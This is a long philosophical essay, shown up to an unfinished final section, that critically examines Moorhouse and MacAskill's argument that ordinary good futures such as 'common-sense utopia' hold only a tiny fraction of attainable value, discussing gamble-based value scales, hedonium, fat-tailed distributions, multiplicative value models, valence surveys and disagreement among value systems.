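# Do lesser goods keep their terminal value when the best outcome is pursued hard?

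## The question, and what "near zero" means

An outcome can be very good and still fall far short of the best outcome the same resources could have produced. Philosophers, mostly those who write about the long-term future, now study the size of that shortfall. A civilisation with far better technology than today's could turn matter and energy into almost anything, and some of the things it could make may be far more valuable than the rest. If so, a future that most people would call wonderful might hold only a thousandth or a billionth of the value that was available. Whether ordinary good things (friendship, knowledge, a happy human life) are then worth near zero depends on several premises and on what "near zero" means.

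In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, give the fullest recent statement of the problem. They describe a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere if they prefer, and all are very happy. They may do almost anything that harms nobody else, and they choose among many cultures and communities. Science advances without putting the world at risk, bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals suffer very little.

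In another future, a civilisation that began on Earth has spread to nearly all of the 20 billion or so galaxies within its reach and put them to whatever use is best. The description deliberately leaves "best" open. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters would want the galaxies full of hedonium, the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per unit of resources, while someone with other values would want something else. This future is by stipulation better than common-sense utopia, but how many times better is an open question.

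The question concerns terminal value, the value that something has for its own sake. Instrumental value is the value something has because it helps bring about something else, and money is a clear example. Many goods have both. A friendship may matter for its own sake and also because friends make each other happy. If a technology delivered that happiness without the friend, the friendship would lose that instrumental value but keep any terminal value it has. At present the distinction seldom affects what anyone should do. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, people who disagree about what makes a life go well can still agree to give others money, education or health, since these help on nearly every account of a good life.

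A partial good, relative to a given value system, is something that has terminal value but yields far less of it than the best use of the same resources would. A quiet life of study might be a partial good for someone who values only pleasure, since it contains some, and close to the best possible life for someone who prizes understanding. Hard optimisation means choosing, from a very large range of possible arrangements, the one that scores highest on a given value system. Nobody has ever been able to do this with more than a few options, and the argument below is about what happens to partial goods when someone can.

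### The argument

Condensed from several parts of *No Easy Eutopia*, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The best use of resources is far more value-efficient than almost any other use. (Value-efficiency is the terminal value obtained per unit of resources, counting matter, energy, space and time.)
2. Value systems disagree about which use that is.
3. Value grows in proportion to resources: twice the resources, equally well used, give twice the value.
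4. So, on any one value system, almost every good outcome has a tiny fraction of the attainable value.

A little arithmetic shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that the best use of resources is *k* times as value-efficient as every other good use. This is a crude stand-in for premise 1, which really concerns a fat-tailed distribution, a spread in which a few extreme cases are many times larger than the typical one. Let *f* be the fraction of all reachable resources that a civilisation puts to any good use, and *s* the fraction that it puts to the best use. Given premise 3, the outcome has this share of the attainable value:

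*s* + (*f* − *s*) / *k*

A civilisation that fills the reachable universe with good things (*f* = 1) but never makes the best thing (*s* = 0) gets 1/*k*. If *k* is a thousand, that is 0.001.

Common-sense utopia does much worse, because *f* is tiny. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat it as limited to the Solar System. They estimate that if an ideal society filled our own galaxy and nobody made very good use of the others, a best feasible future would still be 20 billion times as valuable, which leaves the ideal society with one 20-billionth of what was attainable. So premise 3 alone is enough to put common-sense utopia near zero, even if its people lead the best possible lives. Premise 1 adds the less obvious claim that a civilisation of any size can fall far short because it is full of the wrong good things. If premise 3 is false, though, and total value levels off below some ceiling, a civilisation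 can make up for inefficient goods by making a great many of them.

Premise 2 is relevant to *s* because if everyone who thought hard about the best use of resources agreed on it, society might steer towards that use, and *s* could approach 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the disagreement with "happiness machines", blissful beings with no meaningful autonomy or growth. For someone who counts only conscious experience, a universe of them could be close to ideal, and a universe of people who strive, learn and love one another could be a huge waste. Someone who also counts knowledge and friendship could reach the opposite conclusion about both.

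But disagreement alone does not make *s* small, since two groups that split the universe evenly would each get at least half of what they could have had. The "almost every" in the conclusion therefore depends on a further assumption about which outcomes are likely. When Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what proportion of futures come close to the best, they count futures in which people push no harder than they do today for the best outcome as such, and they leave trade and compromise to a companion essay. Someone could resist the conclusion by rejecting this assumption while accepting all three premises.

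### Putting a number on a future

To express a future's value as a fraction, Moorhouse and MacAskill use a scale with two fixed points. Extinction is 0, meaning that the human population falls to zero and nothing of moral value succeeds it. A best feasible future is 1, defined as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. One future in ten thousand is at least that good, and a few of those may be much better. The percentile is based on the probabilities that a much better informed observer would assign, though even that observer could not predict the outcomes of chaotic processes.

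Every other future gets its number from a gamble. Call the best feasible future *B*, extinction *E*, and the future in question *F*. A footnote to *No Easy Eutopia* sets out the rule: find the probability *p* at which a gamble on *B*, with *E* if the gamble fails, is exactly as good as having *F* for certain. That probability is the value of *F*. In symbols, with ~ for "exactly as good as":

*v*(*F*) = *p* if and only if *F* ~ (*p* chance of *B*, 1 − *p* chance of *E*)

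A future worth 0.5 is thus as good as a coin toss between *B* and extinction. A future worth more than 0.5 counts as mostly great. Futures worse than extinction fall below 0. A dystopia is worth −1 if a coin toss between it and *B* is as good as certain extinction.

We need gambles because a ranking of certain outcomes gives only their order. Someone who thinks the universe of the best things is slightly better than common-sense utopia and someone who thinks it is a billion times better will both choose it if they can have either future for certain. Their choices differ only when the better future comes with a risk, and the amount of risk each thinks is worth taking measures how much better they think that future is.

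The method works only for value systems whose ranking of prospects (sets of outcomes with a probability for each) meets certain conditions. Moorhouse and MacAskill take these conditions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theorem, but apply them to what is better overall rather than to what an individual prefers.

- *Completeness*: of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
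- *Transitivity*: if one prospect is at least as good as another, and that one is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- *Continuity*: if *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*. This is what gives every future between extinction and the best a place on the scale.
- *Independence*: if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect. One consequence is that a larger chance of the best future (otherwise extinction) always beats a smaller one.

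If a view meets all four conditions, outcomes can be given numbers so that one prospect is better than another exactly when its probability-weighted average is higher. The zero and the unit can be chosen freely, as on a thermometer, and those choices fix all the other numbers. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not claim that every reasonable view meets the conditions. A view might treat some outcomes as incomparable, or leave out impartial goodness altogether. But a view can meet the conditions without being consequentialist, that is, without holding that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its results are.

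The numbers have practical consequences, which is part of why people argue about them. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the collection that contains the essay, offers an illustration close to his own estimates. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that the future is worth 0.1 if it does. Making survival certain would then add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Raising every surviving future to the best feasible level would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Put 0.9 in place of 0.1 and the balance reverses: certain survival adds 0.18 and perfecting the survivors adds 0.08. (None of this takes account of how hard either would be, and MacAskill thinks that improving surviving futures is probably the harder job.)

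### The gamble that looks wrong

In an illustrative table, Moorhouse and MacAskill value common-sense utopia at 0.0001, on a view that sets no upper limit on value. On this scale, extinction is worth 0 and a best feasible future is worth 1. Suppose someone could swap that utopia for a 1-in-1,000 chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001, ten times the value of the certain utopia, so it is the better prospect. The two would be equally good if the chance were 1 in 10,000.

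It is hard to feel that this is right, because one option gives a hundred billion happy and free people at every moment, with no hidden drawback, while the other almost certainly leaves nobody. In their own summary of the essay, *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill use much better odds for the gamble, a 10% chance of the best outcome and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. They report that their intuitive judgement still strongly favours common-sense utopia, but they argue that this intuition is mistaken.

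Many readers reason in the other direction. If common-sense utopia for certain really is better than a 10% chance of the best outcome, then its value is above 0.1. The formula above cannot give a value that high when *f* is one solar system's share of 20 billion galaxies. So either value does not grow in proportion to resources, or one of the four conditions on the ordering fails. The reader may well be surer of their judgment about the gamble than of proportionality or any of the conditions, and testing a principle against such a judgment is ordinary in ethics. The objection gets stronger as the chance of the best outcome shrinks, and philosophers call views that accept such gambles however long the odds "fanatical".

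The intuition about the gamble should be treated with some caution, because most people will imagine somebody choosing it, and it may be very wrong to stake everyone's life on a small chance, whatever the prize. But the scale concerns which prospect is better, and a prospect can be better to hope for without being permissible to choose. *No Easy Eutopia* makes this explicit in its footnotes, using the example of a non-consequentialist reason against taking large risks on other people's behalf. The intuition counts against the premises only if people still have it when the lottery is a natural event that nobody chooses, and an onlooker merely hopes for one prospect or the other. Many people probably would still have it, though somewhat less strongly.

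Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer an explanation for why wonderful but modest futures look nearly ideal. People tend to think that one particular thing would make their lives almost perfect, then notice how much room for improvement is left once they have it. Something similar could happen with whole societies. People used to common-sense utopia might see large improvements still to make, then make them and see more. This is a decent reason to distrust the sense that common-sense utopia is near the top, but it doesn't support any particular low number. An effect of this kind could make a true value of 0.4 look like 0.9, and the 10% gamble would still look bad at 0.4. They also concede that judgements about the value of the future are easily biased, because little experience or theory constrains them. Such bias could affect the premises as much as the intuition.

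### Little value compared with what?

People who hear that a good future is worth "near zero" can take away any of three claims:

- A partial good has no terminal value.
- A partial good has little terminal value compared with the maximum.
- A partial good should lose whenever it competes with the best.

The premises directly support only the claim about comparison with the maximum, since that is just what the conclusion of the argument states.

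They do not support the claim that partial goods have no terminal value, and are hard to reconcile with it. A future worth 0.0001 is better than extinction, which would not be true if its value were exactly 0. Moorhouse and MacAskill say in a footnote to *No Easy Eutopia* that the vast majority of possible uses of resources are of "essentially zero value". This does not imply that a happy human life is worthless, because possible uses include every arrangement of matter, and most of those contain no life or experience.

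A future's score also depends on how good the best feasible future is. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If value grows with resources, this meant that the best feasible future was at least a billion times better than anyone had supposed. The score of common-sense utopia therefore fell by the same factor, even though the people in it would have the same lives and the same friends as before.

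Moorhouse has made much the same point. In April 2026 he answered readers' questions during the Effective Altruism Forum's week on the *Better Futures* essays, which Tremlett (2026) announced in *Better Futures Highlight Week*. Replying to a reader who suspected that the future would be neutral on average, Moorhouse (2026), in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, warned of a "missing mood" in the way he and MacAskill measure futures. He wrote that describing a future as a tiny fraction of the best wrongly makes it sound barren or hollow. Even the present world with all its harm and pain removed might be only a tiny fraction of the best. He added that common-sense utopia would still be enormously better than today, and that the joy, freedom and discovery in such a "near-zero world" would be "entirely real".

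This seems right, and it follows from how the scale works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a continuation of the present is worth 0.00001 and common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001. Moving from one to the other would be a tenfold improvement, perhaps larger than any in history, but would cover less than a ten-thousandth of the scale. Everything anyone has ever enjoyed may lie in the part of the scale that rounds to zero. MacAskill similarly says that the gap between today's world and common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the gap between common-sense utopia and the best feasible futures.

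The wording of the series makes it easy to confuse a future that has almost no value with one that has almost none compared with the best outcome. MacAskill speaks of avoiding "roughly zero-value futures", and his examples are human extinction and a takeover by AI systems that do not share human values. Read literally, the phrase would also cover a common-sense utopia worth 0.0001. A reader who confuses the two meanings will treat a hundred billion happy people as a kind of catastrophe, when their existence would be a loss only compared with what might have existed instead.

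Moorhouse's reply is weaker against the claim that partial goods should lose. The joys of a near-zero world can be real and the 1-in-1,000 gamble can still be the better prospect, since the arithmetic already includes those joys at their full worth. Concluding that anyone ought to take the gamble also requires a principle of choice, such as that one must always pick the better prospect. Neither author asserts such a principle. MacAskill writes that he does not claim one should always maximise the good, whatever the sacrifice and whatever the means. In the same discussion, Moorhouse distinguishes the actions that maximise expected value from the actions that are right, and he has some sympathy with readers who reject a long shot at a great future as fanatical. Other principles require only an outcome that is good enough.

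Even if we accept the maximising principle and every premise of the argument, partial goods can win when they compete with the best future. A guaranteed future worth 0.0001 beats a 1-in-20,000 chance of the best, which has an expected value of only 0.00005. Whether real choices are closer to this case or to the 1-in-1,000 case depends on how likely anyone is to bring about the best future, and the argument has no premise about that. Many choices do not require a trade-off between partial goods and the best future. Moorhouse hopes that aiming for great futures and steadily improving on the default ones will involve similar actions in practice. His example is the concentration of power, which looks bad for both.

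## How much more the best use of resources could yield

Premise 1 is that *k*, the ratio of the value of the best use of resources to the value of other good uses, is large. How large it must be depends on the conclusion. Moorhouse and MacAskill need only a modest *k* to show that few futures are mostly great. If *k* is 3, a universe of merely good things achieves a third of the attainable value, and a mostly-great future needs more than half. For such a universe to be worth next to nothing by comparison, *k* must be in the hundreds or thousands. The evidence that *k* is 3 is much better than the evidence that it is a thousand.

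One use of resources can be more value-efficient than another either because it produces something more valuable or because it produces something equally valuable from less matter, energy, space and time.

### Hedonium

Carl Shulman's blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) introduced the word "hedonium" for computing hardware that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy, and called the equivalent for pain "dolorium". The EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry widens the definition from hardware to the universe's resources. It also lists a broader term, "utilitronium", which can cover whatever a view treats as the ultimate bearer of value, such as satisfied preferences.

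Shulman was writing for hedonistic utilitarians, who add up all pleasure and subtract all pain. He argued that resources could yield far more pleasure than they do now. The Sun puts out many times more energy than goes into life on Earth, and animal nervous systems use only part of the energy that life receives. Very efficient computers could use much less energy to run software that does what those nervous systems do. Engineers could then strip the software down to the features that produce pleasure. If a civilisation used even a modest part of a galaxy to run it, all human and animal life on Earth would be negligible in the hedonist's total. Shulman thought that even advanced hardware optimised for other tasks would matter orders of magnitude less.

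Most of this gap has nothing to do with *k*. A civilisation can capture more sunlight whatever it wants to make, and more efficient computing lets the same resources run more digital scholars or families as well as more digital bliss. Only the stripping down sets hedonium apart from other good uses of the same hardware, and Shulman doesn't estimate how much computation it would save. Suppose that a mind's pleasure takes 1% of its computation, and that the rest (perception, planning, memory) could be removed without loss. Stripping it down would then cut the computation by a factor of 100. But Shulman allows that pleasure might involve conscious reflection and links to memory and decision-making, in which case less could be removed.

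Engineers might also make the pleasure more intense. Shulman argues that human experience is a poor guide to how intense pleasure can be, because pleasure and pain evolved to steer animals towards reproduction. An animal loses far more reproductive success by dying than it gains from a single sex act, so the pain of a deadly injury may well exceed the pleasure of an orgasm. An artificial mind need not have the same limits. In the comments, the writer Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that horrific pain is easy to induce while pleasure is hard. If pleasure requires rarer and more orderly states, it will take more energy to produce. Shulman replied that evolution had tied pain to damage, and that people designing a mind need not copy that link.

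Gwern then asked whether these minds would have any contact with the outside world. If they do, and they care about how things really are there, making them happy takes as many resources as making the world the way they want it. So the bliss that takes the fewest resources is an option only under value systems in which it doesn't matter whether the bliss is about anything. If happiness should be founded on real friendship or real discovery, then the friendship and the discovery require resources too.

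"Pleasure per joule" may also have no definite meaning. Simon Knutsson (2017), in a reply to Shulman, imagines someone asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. Nobody could answer without first defining a unit of fear. One proposal from philosophy is to count the smallest differences in pleasure that a subject can notice. Knutsson suspects that a machine built to maximise such differences might produce huge numbers of them and still seem only to exploit the measure, because we might not recognise it as enjoying itself more than a human does.

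Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value on a scale of gambles, which gives a partial answer. Suppose that a second of ordinary happiness for certain is exactly as good as a 1-in-1,000 chance of a second of some new bliss, with nothing otherwise. Then the bliss is worth 1,000 times as much, and the comparison doesn't require a natural unit of pleasure. But an engineer could no longer measure *k*, because it depends partly on how a value system ranks gambles between familiar experiences and experiences nobody has had. A hedonist who is unsure of that ranking cannot settle it by learning more about hardware.

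Some people would not accept that there is any such bliss to rank. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes Epicurean views on which the complete absence of pain is the "limit of pleasure". On such a view, a perfectly contented person is already as well off as anyone could be, and the only possible improvement is to achieve that contentment with fewer resources.

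### The shape of the spread

Moorhouse and MacAskill make a more general case, which does not require pleasure to be the only good. If value grows in proportion to resources, each parcel of resources contributes to the total independently of the others. Some arrangement must then produce the most value per unit of resources (several could tie exactly, but they think this unlikely), and the best outcome contains as many copies of it as possible. They do not claim to know what it is. It might be as big as a planet and last for an epoch, or it might be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They find it very plausible that, of the astronomical range of things future beings could do with resources, only a small fraction would produce more than half as much value per unit as the best.

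How far the best option exceeds a typical one depends largely on the shape of the distribution. Even with a vast number of options, the difference can be small. The tallest of eight billion people, for example, is less than twice as tall as the average adult. The table uses invented numbers to compare a normal distribution (the bell curve) with two lognormal ones, in which the logarithm of value-efficiency follows a bell curve. All three have a median of 100.

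| Spread of value-efficiency | One-in-a-million arrangement, compared with the median | One-in-a-trillion arrangement, compared with the median | Share of arrangements more than half as efficient as the one-in-a-million one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 15 | 1.7 times | 2.1 times | 83% |
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 1 | 116 times | 1,100 times | 25 in a million |
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 3 | 1.6 million times | 1.5 billion times | 3 in a million |

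If the efficiency of arrangements is normally distributed, searching a trillion arrangements instead of a million hardly improves the best result, and five out of six arrangements are more than half as efficient as the best in a million. If efficiency is lognormally distributed with a log standard deviation of 3, the same wider search makes the best result almost a thousand times as efficient. A log standard deviation of 3 is a strong assumption, because it means that an arrangement one standard deviation above the median is about 20 times as efficient as the median.

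The size of the spread also depends on which uses are compared. The relevant ones are the best use and the others that people with decent values might choose, since a civilisation deciding what to do with a galaxy won't pick an arrangement at random. The spread among those could be much narrower than the spread among all possible uses. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, for example, but we can't learn from this how much better the best novel is than a good one. So premise 1 gets little support from the footnote in MacAskill's collection that calls most possible uses essentially valueless and gives this as a reason to expect few to come near the best.

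Moorhouse and MacAskill argue partly by analogy that value has a fat-tailed distribution among good uses of resources. Wealth, city size, the popularity of creative works and citations of scientific papers all have fat-tailed distributions. They think the ratio of value to cost does too, both among consumer goods and among global health programmes.

Most of these are instrumental goods, which people want for what they lead to, and a fat tail in an instrumental good need not produce a fat tail in the terminal good it serves. Someone with ten thousand times the typical fortune does not have ten thousand times the typical happiness. If the last million adds much less to a life than the first, wealth can have an extremely fat tail while the value of wealthy lives has a thin one.

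The analogy with global health is closer. When one programme does a hundred times as much good per dollar as another, it usually does so by providing healthy years more cheaply, not by providing better ones. Value-efficiency also depends on the resources needed to produce each good, so a large spread in those requirements would matter. But the spread in global health exists partly because donors and governments have not moved their money to the cheapest options. A civilisation with the technology to find the most resource-efficient way of making bliss could presumably do the same for friendship or understanding, and the gap between the best use and the others would shrink as it did so.

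### When goods multiply

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give a reason to expect a gap. They suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several fairly independent factors, so one low factor makes the total value low however high the others are. A footnote in MacAskill's collection gives an example with six factors scored 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

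In the toy model, a future's value is the product of *N* independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, so the average value is 0.5 to the power *N*, or about 0.03 with five factors. In that five-factor case, a future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, about 7% of the 0.48 at the 99.9th percentile.

At the 99.99th percentile, the essay's benchmark for a best feasible future, the score rises to 0.64, and only about six futures in a thousand score more than half of that. The best future scores only about 70 times as high as the median. That gap is large enough to make mostly-great futures rare, but the median future is still worth far more than a millionth of the best.

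The result is also sensitive to details of the model that nobody has good evidence about. The table shows how several changes to the model affect it.

| Model | Average value | Best feasible (99.99th percentile) | Median as a share of best feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five factors from 0 to 1, multiplied | 0.03 | 0.64 | 1.5% |
| Ten factors from 0 to 1, multiplied | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.06% |
| Five factors that always rise and fall together, multiplied | 0.17 | 1.00 | 3% |
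| Five factors from 0.5 to 1, multiplied | 0.24 | 0.81 | 27% |
| Five factors from 0 to 1, multiplied, then the fifth root taken | 0.40 | 0.91 | 43% |
| Five factors from 0 to 1, averaged | 0.50 | 0.92 | 55% |

Doubling the number of factors widens the gap from about 70 to about 1,800. Raising each factor's floor from 0 to 0.5 nearly closes it, because then no single failure can remove more than half of the value. Averaging the factors instead of multiplying them eliminates the effect, and the median future becomes mostly great. The factors might also move together, if a society that gets one moral question right tends to get the others right. In that case the median future is still poor, but about 13% of futures are mostly great.

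Taking the fifth root is the most instructive change. A future that scores 0 on any factor is still worth nothing, as in the original model, but halving one factor now removes only 13% of the value instead of half, and the median future has 43% of the value of the best. Defenders of the model therefore need to show that moderate shortfalls in factors such as autonomy or diversity would greatly reduce a future's value, not just that a complete lack of either would ruin it.

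The product model does not quite produce a fat upper tail, either. Another footnote states that if value-efficiency is a product of performance on many dimensions, its distribution will be fat-tailed. This is right when each dimension can go very high, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a bell curve. But each factor in the toy model is capped at 1, so no future can exceed 107 times the five-factor median. A lognormal distribution with the same spread of logarithms would have a 99.99th percentile about 4,000 times its median.

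Whether goods multiply together depends on which goods they are. Population and happiness do, since the total happiness in a future is the number of happy beings times how happy each one is. If the beings turn out not to be conscious, the future has no value for a hedonist. Moorhouse and MacAskill use total utilitarianism as their example of such a case because it rates even a cosmically large future as almost worthless if the wrong kind of being fills it.

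Happiness, autonomy and diversity are harder to place in the table. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future of happy, free clones could be missing a great deal, and so could one with many kinds of happy, engineered drones. Both judgements seem right. But if these goods strictly multiply, a universe of identical happy people has zero diversity and is therefore worth nothing, and someone who thinks that each of those lives is good for the person living it cannot accept that. The same problem arises with a contented dog or a delighted baby, neither of which has much autonomy. For most people, these goods probably partly add up and partly reinforce one another, which puts them between the first and last rows of the table.

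A similar doubt applies to Moorhouse and MacAskill's example from ordinary life. They describe someone for whom everything is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression, and suggest that this person's wellbeing may be closer to that of a median life than to that of the best life. They are very likely right. But depression, besides being bad in itself, stops people from enjoying their friends, work and food. Together, these harms could explain the whole effect even if the terminal values simply add.

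### What people report about their best experiences

If some experiences are already hundreds of times better than others, it is easier to believe that future ones could be better still. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who wrote that one could trade ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy. They doubt that either man meant it literally, but if Dostoevsky did, and the bliss lasted five seconds, each second of it was worth about 60 million seconds of the life he would have traded.

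They also cite a survey from *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023), in which Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that the most intense pleasures and pains open to people are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and that they occur often enough to matter for policy. ("Valence" is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is.) The Qualia Research Institute, where Gómez-Emilsson worked on the idea, paid for the survey and had already argued for a long-tailed scale in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*.

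The survey ran in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy discarded 13 of the 110 responses as probable bots or people not taking it seriously. The remaining 97 respondents named their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences and rated them on a slider from 0 to 10. The main question was how many times more intense the top experience was than the second. After removing ambiguous and inconsistent answers, the researchers had 77 usable responses for pleasure and 77 for pain.

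The median answer was 2, for both. At least three quarters of the clean sample gave a ratio of 1.5 or more. The researchers argue that if the top experience is twice as intense as the runner-up, only about six such steps would take a person down to a hundredth of the top. (Strictly, six halvings give a 64th and seven give a 128th.)

This counting assumes that the steps stay the same size, but in a fat-tailed distribution they typically get smaller as you move down from the top. In a Pareto distribution, for example, if the top item is typically twice the runner-up, the runner-up is typically only 1.4 times the third. Seven steps down from the top then typically cover a factor of about 11, rather than the 128 that doubling at every step would give. The full range from mildest to most intense may still exceed 100, but the ratio between the top two experiences is weak evidence for that.

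Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people who each recall 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences, drawing the intensities from either a normal or a lognormal distribution. The lognormal version matched the pattern of reported ratios better at almost every point. But they rescaled every set of ratios to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so the comparison covers only the shape of the pattern, not the size of the ratios. They tested no other kinds of distribution. And if people are bad at estimating ratios, with some saying 2 and others 10 for much the same difference, their errors alone could produce a long tail of answers.

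Most respondents' scores don't match the ratios they stated. Someone who rates two pleasures at 10 and 8 implies a ratio of 1.25, but 88% of respondents stated a larger ratio than their scores implied for pleasure, and 86% did for pain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think that people compress the top of the scale, so the step from 9 to 10 may represent a tenfold difference in feeling. It's equally possible that asking "how many times" invites large numbers. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and the researchers describe their support for the hypothesis as tentative and ask for a larger study.

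Other evidence they mention is closer to what premise 1 needs. Schmidt, who created the Schmidt Sting Index, a scale of insect stings, suggested that ten honey bee stings equal one harvester ant sting, and ten of those equal one bullet ant sting. His comparison directly estimates how many of one experience it takes to match another, and it spans a factor of 100. However, it is one man's judgement and it is about pain.

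Even if the intensity of experience were proven to span a hundredfold range, we still wouldn't know how much value a unit of resources could yield. Knutsson points out that a hedonistic utilitarian wants the largest sum of pleasure, not the greatest intensity, and that nobody knows whether optimised hardware would get a larger sum from a few intense experiences or many mild ones. If a hundredfold increase in intensity takes a hundred times the energy, the pleasure per joule stays the same. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy discuss a related objection to their hypothesis, that if intense feelings take a lot of energy, evolution should have kept them only as strong as they need to be. They answer that many separate triggers might, on rare occasions, all fire together, so the capacity for feeling has to be much larger than everyday life requires. This may answer the objection to the hundredfold range,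 but it doesn't show that intense experiences take little energy.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, since Russell and Dostoevsky had very similar brains, more complex and more interconnected minds could be capable of much better experiences than humans are. Evidence from other animals gives this only limited support. Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the Intensity of Valenced Experience Across Species* concludes that it is more reasonable to think humans have roughly the same range of intensity as other mammals than to think the human range is much wider. If so, the extra complexity of the human brain has not made much more intense experiences possible. But natural selection shaped all of those brains for much the same purposes, and nobody has yet built a mind specifically to have good experiences.

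### Not knowing the shape

The shape of the spread is uncertain, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think this uncertainty helps their case. They argue that someone who is merely unsure whether value-efficiency has a fat tail should expect a distribution that has one. They cite the economist Martin Weitzman's work on catastrophic climate change for the same effect.

The mathematics is sound. Suppose someone gives 90% probability to the normal distribution from the first table and 10% to the lognormal one with a log standard deviation of 3. Their expected distribution is the average of the two, weighted by those probabilities. Far from the median, the normal distribution contributes almost nothing, so the tail of the average is about a tenth of the lognormal tail. The one-in-a-million arrangement in the averaged distribution is about 360,000 times as efficient as the median. If the lognormal distribution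 gets 1% instead of 10%, the figure is still about 70,000.

But this person still thinks it 90% likely that the best arrangement is only 1.7 times as good as the median, and gives premise 1 a 10% chance. The averaged distribution describes their state of mind, so it would be a mistake to infer from it that premise 1 is probably true.

Their expectations also depend on which use they take as the unit of value. If the typical good use is worth 1 in either case, the best use is worth 1.7 with 90% probability and 1.6 million with 10% probability, which averages about 156,000. If the best use is worth 1 instead, the typical use is worth 0.58 with 90% probability and almost nothing with 10% probability, which averages about 0.53. The same beliefs seem to show both that the best use is 156,000 times as good as the typical one and that it is less than twice as good.

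This resembles a puzzle about two sealed envelopes, one of which holds twice as much money as the other. Someone holding one envelope can call its contents 1 unit and reason that the other contains either 2 units or half a unit, an average of 1.25, so they seem to gain by swapping. The same reasoning applies whichever envelope they hold. The reasoning is wrong because it treats the contents of the first envelope as a fixed amount, when that amount differs between the two cases.

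The same problem arises when people compare the welfare of humans, other animals and possible artificial minds. The essay *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* argues that human welfare should be the unit there, because people understand what welfare is worth through their own experiences, which they value directly. If that is right, the unit here should also be something familiar, such as a day of ordinary happiness. A day like that is worth the same to the person living it whether or not a far better use of resources exists, whereas the value of "the best use" changes with the answer to the question in doubt. So 156,000 is the figure to use when deciding how much finding the best use would be worth, not 0.53, which is an average share.

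We can measure value in a fixed, familiar unit, such as a day of ordinary happiness, when we are uncertain about facts, like how much pleasure a joule of energy can produce. If we are instead unsure whether extreme bliss matters more than contentment, we are weighing different value systems, and the unit may not be worth the same in each.

The expected prize also depends on how fast confidence falls as the claimed gap grows. A 1% chance that the best use is a thousand times as valuable as the typical use adds 10 times the typical use's value to the best use's expected value. A one-in-a-billion chance that it is a million times as valuable adds only 0.001 times the typical use's value. Someone who is "merely uncertain" about the gap could be in either situation.

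With the beliefs in the example, though, and if value grows in proportion to resources, a person should rate a universe full of typical good things as exactly as good as a gamble with a 1-in-156,000 chance of a universe full of the best things, and extinction otherwise. The same person is 90% sure that a better informed observer would put the chance that makes the two equally good at 58%.

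## Why value systems part when each is pursued hard

Philosophers usually sort theories of what makes a life go well into three families. Hedonists count only pleasure and the absence of pain. Preference theorists count how far people get what they want. Objective-list theorists count several goods, usually including knowledge, friendship and achievement, and hold that these improve a life whether or not they bring pleasure. Adherents of all three would give the head of a hospital nearly the same advice, but if premise 2 is right, their advice to someone deciding what to do with a galaxy would be obviously different.

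Today, hedonists, preference theorists and objective-list theorists rank most of the options open to a charity or a government in nearly the same order, mainly because they all value health, wealth, freedom and other goods instrumentally. They might agree this much even if their terminal goods were unrelated.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this agreement will probably break down as people run out of instrumental goods to provide. Once everyone is healthy and rich, further improvements have to come from terminal goods, and better technology lets people aim at very specific ones. They imagine a life that is deliberately made more and more pleasant, and might eventually become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any meaningful preferences left. A preference theorist would welcome the early changes, such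 as curing the person's back pain, but might think the later ones made the life worse.

A preference theorist with the same technology could reach an equally odd result. The most efficient way to satisfy a great many strong preferences may be to create beings who passionately want things that are already true, such as seven being a prime number. Some preference theorists avoid this by refusing to count preferences that they would have to create. An objective-list theorist would think it a huge waste to produce either the bliss or these satisfied preferences, since neither involves much friendship or discovery.

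Moorhouse and MacAskill also imagine two people working through their lists of improvements to the world. Both lists start with curing easily curable diseases, followed by ending extreme poverty. Eventually the lists diverge, and one person's next step rules out a near-best future by the other's standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that this might happen only once the world is very different from today's.

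### From a missing value to diverging tails

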